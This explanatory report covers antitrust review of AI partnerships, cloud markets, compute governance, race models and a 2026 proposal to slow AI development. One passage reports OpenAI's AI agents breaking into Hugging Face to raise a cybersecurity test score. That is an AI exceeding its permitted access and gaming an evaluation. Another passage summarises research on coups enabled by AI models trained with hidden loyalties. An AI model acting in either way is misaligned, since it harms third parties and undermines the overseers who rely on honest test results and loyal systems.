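The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's power over OpenAI in much more detail. UK merger law recognises three levels of control: the ability to influence a company's policy (material influence), the ability to determine it in practice (de facto control), and full legal control. Reaching any of these levels, or moving from one to a higher one, can count as a merger. The CMA has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, starting from the merger or the disclosure of its main facts, whichever is later.

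According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, and Microsoft agreed that it had. The CMA did not investigate at the time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing that investment had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

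Events in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and the board took him back within days. The CMA opened its investigation that December. It found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and little direct contact with the board. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition for his return.

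The rest of the evidence was also mixed. Microsoft's hold on compute had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to collaborate with one of Microsoft's software rivals, which did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. In September 2024 it described how Microsoft could put pressure on it, but the two companies were renegotiating their contract around then, which gave OpenAI a reason to stress this.

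Microsoft argued that OpenAI acted independently, pointing out that it had made a deal with Apple, launched a product aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and raised money from other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft also loosened its exclusive right to supply compute. Six weeks later, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI but could not control its policy. There had been no new merger, so the CMA had no jurisdiction, and it took no view on whether the partnership harmed competition.

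The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute, which came more than a year into the investigation, so an earlier decision might have gone the other way. Oddly, the legal test also lets an investor that gains a lot of influence over a small company keep that influence when the company becomes important, as long as the investor's control never reaches the next level in the test.

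The CMA did not reach the question of harm. If it had, it would have asked whether Microsoft could deny OpenAI's models to rival clouds and software companies. The evidence on this was mixed. Customers in a CMA survey rated OpenAI's models the best available, but the CMA had provisionally found that access to models was not yet a strong reason for choosing a cloud.

### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

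Microsoft had exclusive rights both to supply OpenAI's compute and to offer its models, and it gave them up in stages.

| Date | OpenAI's compute | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft becomes the exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft alone sells technology from the partnership |
| 2021 | No change | OpenAI may sell some of it too |
| January 2023 | The companies reaffirm exclusivity | Microsoft has an exclusive licence, and OpenAI must host its models on Azure |
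| January 2025 | Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI may build more elsewhere, mainly for research and training | Outside developers can still reach the models only through Azure |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up first refusal, and OpenAI commits another $250bn to Azure | Azure keeps its exclusive right to serve developers |
| April 2026 | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" | OpenAI may sell through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive |

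Under the April agreement, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, new OpenAI products normally reach Azure first, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports another revision in July, but the main concession it describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access to the models, was already in the April terms.

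The charge that Microsoft had locked OpenAI in is much weaker now that exclusivity has ended, but the two companies still depend heavily on each other. Deals with OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

ChatGPT users also sued Microsoft in a US court over the former exclusivity, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

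### Other partnerships in Britain

The CMA closed three other partnership cases in 2024 because it lacked jurisdiction. It found that Microsoft's stake in the French lab Mistral was too small to give it material influence, and that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. In the Amazon case, Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply fell short of the 25% threshold, so the CMA did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had.

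Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review some deals in which one party is very large in the UK and the other sells little there. This power might have covered Amazon's investment, but the CMA would still have had to show that the investment gave Amazon material influence.

Outside merger law, the CMA has published principles for foundation models. They include ready access to inputs such as compute, diverse business models and types of AI model, and enough choice for customers. The principles guide the CMA's work but do not bind companies. The CMA accepts that partnerships can help a lab get scarce inputs and reach customers sooner, but it worries mainly about large companies using partnerships to neutralise a future competitor.

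### The EU, France and the joint statement

The European Commission reached much the same conclusion as the CMA. In June 2024 it said that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. It then asked Microsoft about the exclusivity clauses, which ordinary antitrust law can cover even without a change of control.

In an opinion on generative AI published that month, the French competition authority warned that big technology companies' minority stakes in labs could weaken competition, and it asked for more transparency about those stakes. It also suggested that the Commission consider applying the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the most important digital platforms, to cloud services that offer access to AI models.

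In July 2024 the Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They named concentrated control of chips, compute, data and expertise as a risk, and said investments and partnerships could let large companies steer the market in their favour. They endorsed the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The statement created no new powers, and each authority still had to apply its own law.

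### The cloud inquiries

The CMA has wider powers over cloud computing as a market than over the partnerships. Its *Cloud services market investigation* found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, both had significant market power, as Slaughter and May's *Cloud “remains central” to CMA’s approach* recounts. When the investigation ended in July 2025, it recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set binding rules for a company's conduct.

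Customers had trouble leaving a cloud because of technical barriers and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, Microsoft also charged AWS and Google materially more for important business software than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure. Microsoft has said that some of its products don't work as fully on other clouds because the underlying technology differs, and it has loosened some licence terms, especially for smaller European providers.

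The inquiry's subject overlaps with the labs' deals, though it did not set out to judge them. It provisionally found that Microsoft, AWS and Google had strong positions in renting out AI chips. The FTC's staff had noted that egress fees could also make it more expensive for labs to switch cloud providers.

In March 2026 the CMA's board decided against a strategic market status investigation into cloud services. It relied instead on steps that Microsoft and AWS had agreed to take to lower egress fees and improve interoperability. Tech Policy Press describes these steps as non-binding. This approach brings changes sooner than a long investigation would, but it gives the CMA less power to enforce them.

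The board chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, including cloud licensing and the AI assistants built into its products. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for this software, with a final decision due in February 2027, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. AWS faces no such case. The CMA (2026) also concluded in October that further action could improve customers' choice of cloud. In November it asked for evidence on the software that cloud developers use to manage access to systems and to run programs across many machines (Kubernetes).

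In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Azure should come under the Digital Markets Act even though they did not meet its usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish both within about a year. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the act's rules suit cloud computing.

### The FTC's Microsoft investigation

Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported that the FTC had opened the investigation in late 2024. Ferguson, who had dismissed the staff's concerns about the partnerships as speculation, became the agency's chairman and continued the investigation. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) says that in early 2026 the agency demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors to learn whether Microsoft bundles AI into Windows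 and Office and makes them harder to use on other clouds. The investigation was still open when Feiner described it later that year in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*.

About a third of the questions in the FTC's first demand to Microsoft were about AI. They reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. The earlier FTC study offers some support for the general idea, since executives at one unnamed cloud company had agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI. Microsoft says its money helped create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups. The investment may have both removed one developer from the market and helped create a stronger one.

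### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

On the day the FTC launched its study of the partnerships, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter criticised technology companies for structuring their AI deals to avoid notifying the authorities. Microsoft had not reported its OpenAI investment because it believed the investment did not amount to control, according to Fortune (2024).

In a reverse acquihire, a company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Such a deal can avoid merger notification. US law requires notice of large purchases of voting shares or assets, but hiring people is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally isn't either. The authorities can still challenge the deal, but they may learn of it only after the staff have moved.

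Microsoft made the best-known early deal in March 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the AI lab Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. The CMA treated the team and its know-how as a business that Microsoft had acquired, so it had jurisdiction. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was not a strong competitor.

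The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, and seven member states asked it to investigate. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotech company Illumina, that countries could not refer mergers to the Commission if they had no power to review them themselves. Germany's authority agreed that Microsoft had made an acquisition but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

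Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI in 2024. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Google paid $2.4 billion that year to hire staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and license its technology. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hire its founder, reportedly for $20 billion. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

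Companies can reply that engineers are free to change jobs, that investors get paid, and that the start-up can still license its technology to others. Groq, for instance, kept its cloud business. But Nvidia's deal with Groq bears more directly than the other deals on who supplies the world's compute, because Groq's chips for running AI models were an alternative to Nvidia's, and Nvidia already dominated sales of AI chips to other companies.

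## Would fewer holders of compute make AI safer?

Competition authorities usually worry when a market has few suppliers. Some AI safety researchers see advantages in having few holders of compute, because a government can watch a few companies more easily than many, and a few developers may feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Their critics think that concentrating so much power is itself dangerous. These arguments concern different companies, since oversight depends mostly on those that make and house the chips, and the pressure to cut corners depends on those that train models with them.

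### Watching a few large sites

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips suit this purpose better than data or software. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy a leaked model. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

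In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to complete a run of that size. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer using that many chips for that long. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report these runs and that governments could keep an international register of chips. Stronger measures would limit how many chips an operator can link together, or require several parties to consent before a risky run can start.

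Most of this would work without concentrated ownership. A register that tracks chips from the factory could cover fifty owners almost as well as five. Having fewer owners would still save inspectors some work, and a large cloud company has the staff to check its customers. But Google and Microsoft also train their own models, so they would sometimes be reporting on themselves.

Sastry and 18 colleagues (five of the 19 worked at OpenAI) warn that badly designed compute controls could invade privacy, leak trade secrets and centralise power. They want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, use monitoring methods that protect privacy, and review the controls regularly. They also expect oversight to weaken as better algorithms and chips make dangerous models cheaper to train. Open-weight models and training over the internet would weaken it further.

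Chip counts also reveal little about what an AI system does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Everyone knew that OpenAI had many chips, but to detect the break-in, a regulator would have needed to see what the agents were doing with them.

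### When does an extra competitor add danger?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and deploys its AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

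Suppose all the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level than that without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Extra teams raise the risk because they reduce the average gap between the top two.

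The result is less simple if each team knows only its own skill. Each team then chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. An extra rival makes every team take fewer precautions at a given level of skill. But the winner is now the best of a larger group, and in this version of the model more skilled teams take more precautions. The formula gives these risks of disaster:

| Range of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Two teams | Five teams |
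|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 37% | 31% |
| 5 | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 1% |

More teams therefore increase the danger when enmity between them is high, but can reduce it when enmity is low or when skill matters much more than the time lost to precautions. *Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that information increases the risk. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams that don't even know their own skill face a 50% risk, which rises to 67% if each team knows its own.

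The model gives only qualified support for concentrating compute. Its teams are AI developers, so a merger between two companies that rent compute to them would leave the number of teams unchanged. Reducing five labs to two would help less if the remaining two were evenly matched and hostile to each other. A single lab would have no competitors, so in the model it would take every precaution. But the model assumes that if the winner develops AI safely, the public is unharmed, whatever the winner does with its power.

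It also assumes that safety only ever slows a team down, which Amodei (2026) disputes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", which requires at least one competitor. He concedes that the commercial pressure to cut corners is also very real. The Hugging Face incident suggests that companies can give in to that pressure, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

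### Compute as power

The AI Now Institute and other anti-monopoly advocates object to concentration even if AI never becomes much more capable. Start-ups, universities and governments all need compute, so its owners can influence what others build and study, and their wealth gives them influence over the rules. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of AI Now discussed separating cloud businesses from model development, much as governments have separated other networks from the companies that use them. That would remove the cloud companies' reason to favour their own models, but the companies could still be just as large.

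Concentration matters more as models become more capable. Korinek and Vipra consider a scenario, which they admit is speculative, in which AI could do any cognitive work a human can. The market for such models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled them would have unprecedented social and political power. Competition policy would then be a way to check that power as well as to keep prices down.

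*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how concentrated control of AI could end in a seizure of power. Until now, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom might refuse. AI systems could replace these people and obey one leader. A developer could also train hidden loyalties into models that the army and civil service later adopt. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan cyberattacks and political strategy. The paper recommends auditing models independently for hidden loyalties and giving several parts of government access to the most capable systems, so that no group has sole access. Both measures are easier with several strong developers, because a government can buy from more than one and use one developer's models to help check another's.

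Concentration can also create a single point of failure. A fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres in October 2025 disrupted apps and websites around the world for much of a day. If nearly everyone used one developer's models, a hidden flaw in its training method could spread just as widely, and no other developer would have an equally capable model to find it. A thief who broke into that developer would also get the best model in the world. But a government can defend one or two sites better than twenty.

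Finally, a regulator may end up serving the companies it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. If only two companies train frontier models, most people who understand those models work for them, and the regulator has to hire and learn from the same two companies. A government whose own offices rely on their models will also hesitate to shut them down. This weakens the case for having only a few sites to monitor, because monitoring is of little use unless the regulator can and will act.

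Both sides accept that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, that control of compute gives leverage over AI, and that very capable AI could do great harm. They disagree about who can be trusted with that leverage, and to some extent they fear different disasters. It takes only one careless developer to release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 4% with two developers and 18% with ten. Seizing power, by contrast, requires an advantage over everyone else, which is harder to get when more developers have comparable models. The best number of developers therefore depends on which disaster is more likely, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely either is.

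### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on where companies could install advanced AI chips. It was the most ambitious attempt at compute governance so far. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Most of the remaining countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each got a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, so a university could still buy a modest cluster.

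Large cloud companies could avoid the caps. A company based in the US or an allied country could apply for a trusted status called "universal validated end user", which required meeting security and reporting standards. With that status, it could put up to 7% of its AI compute in any one capped country, as long as at least 75% stayed in the US and the allied countries. For Google, 7% would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seven times the cap that everyone without special status had to share. CoreWeave could have applied too, but its 7% would have been only about 60,000. Companies based in the capped countries could seek a lesser status with a separate limit. The rule would have steered the growth of AI compute abroad towards the companies that already had the most.

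The rule's supporters could defend this on safety grounds, since a few well-guarded American operators are easier to monitor than hundreds of local buyers, and smugglers find it harder to get chips from them. But the hyperscalers disliked the rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to keep the security standards but drop the caps on the middle group of countries, because he thought the caps would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. Nvidia, which would have sold fewer chips, also opposed the rule. Anthropic supported it and wanted parts tightened.

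Their opposition counts against the theory that the large cloud companies had captured the regulator. The rule could still have favoured them over smaller rivals, since a company can dislike a limit on its own growth even if the limit restricts its competitors more. Smith's preferred version would have kept the part that large companies could comply with most easily.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The administration turned to deals with individual countries. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The cap would have allowed a tenth as many over about three years. A fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Dropping the rule gave up much of the oversight but did little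 to spread control, since American hyperscalers would still run most of the chips.

### The 2026 slowdown proposal

A joint slowdown would directly address the race problem, and four labs could arrange one far more easily than forty. But it would also be an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

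Support for pacing AI development grew quickly after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare, according to Axios. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

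In September Amodei published a three-step plan. Each lab would first give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said that parts of the second would need government support for legal reasons. He argued that a slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time for safety research, and that coordination would let them slow down without losing their commercial advantage.

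Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Trent (2026), who thinks the plan works as a moat, writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried to write an antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the title *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same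 time.

The charge is only partly convincing. A limit on how fast frontier AI advances would give the labs just behind the leaders time to catch up, so on its own it would do little to protect the leaders. It would protect them better if it came with audits and evaluators that a small lab could not afford, or if it saved them from having to outspend each other on every new model. A broad exemption could also cover agreements that have little to do with safety.

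The companies' legal worry had some basis. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big US carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In another case, an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that it was for Congress to decide whether competition is good or bad.

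On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns.

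In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. But working together on safety does not prove an agreement to slow down, and the plaintiffs have no internal documents that show one. If they won on this evidence, lawyers at other companies might well advise against asking whether a safety agreement is lawful.

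*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structuring the labs' safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Structured talks could achieve a good deal, since US law already lets competitors share much safety information and set technical standards together. They would do less to slow the race, because a promise to train the next model more slowly is the kind of agreement most likely to break the law. Congress could solve that problem by imposing the same limit on every lab, since the labs would no longer need an agreement with one another. A legal limit would also put elected politicians, rather than four chief executives, in charge of the pace.

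So far the White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive because the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which he had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

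A lab can also slow down alone, without an exemption. At the end of November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The race model would predict roughly this gap, because a lab that waits alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks labs need to stop altogether. Legislators would also have to decide what to limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will choose a flawed version unless someone works out a better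 one first.
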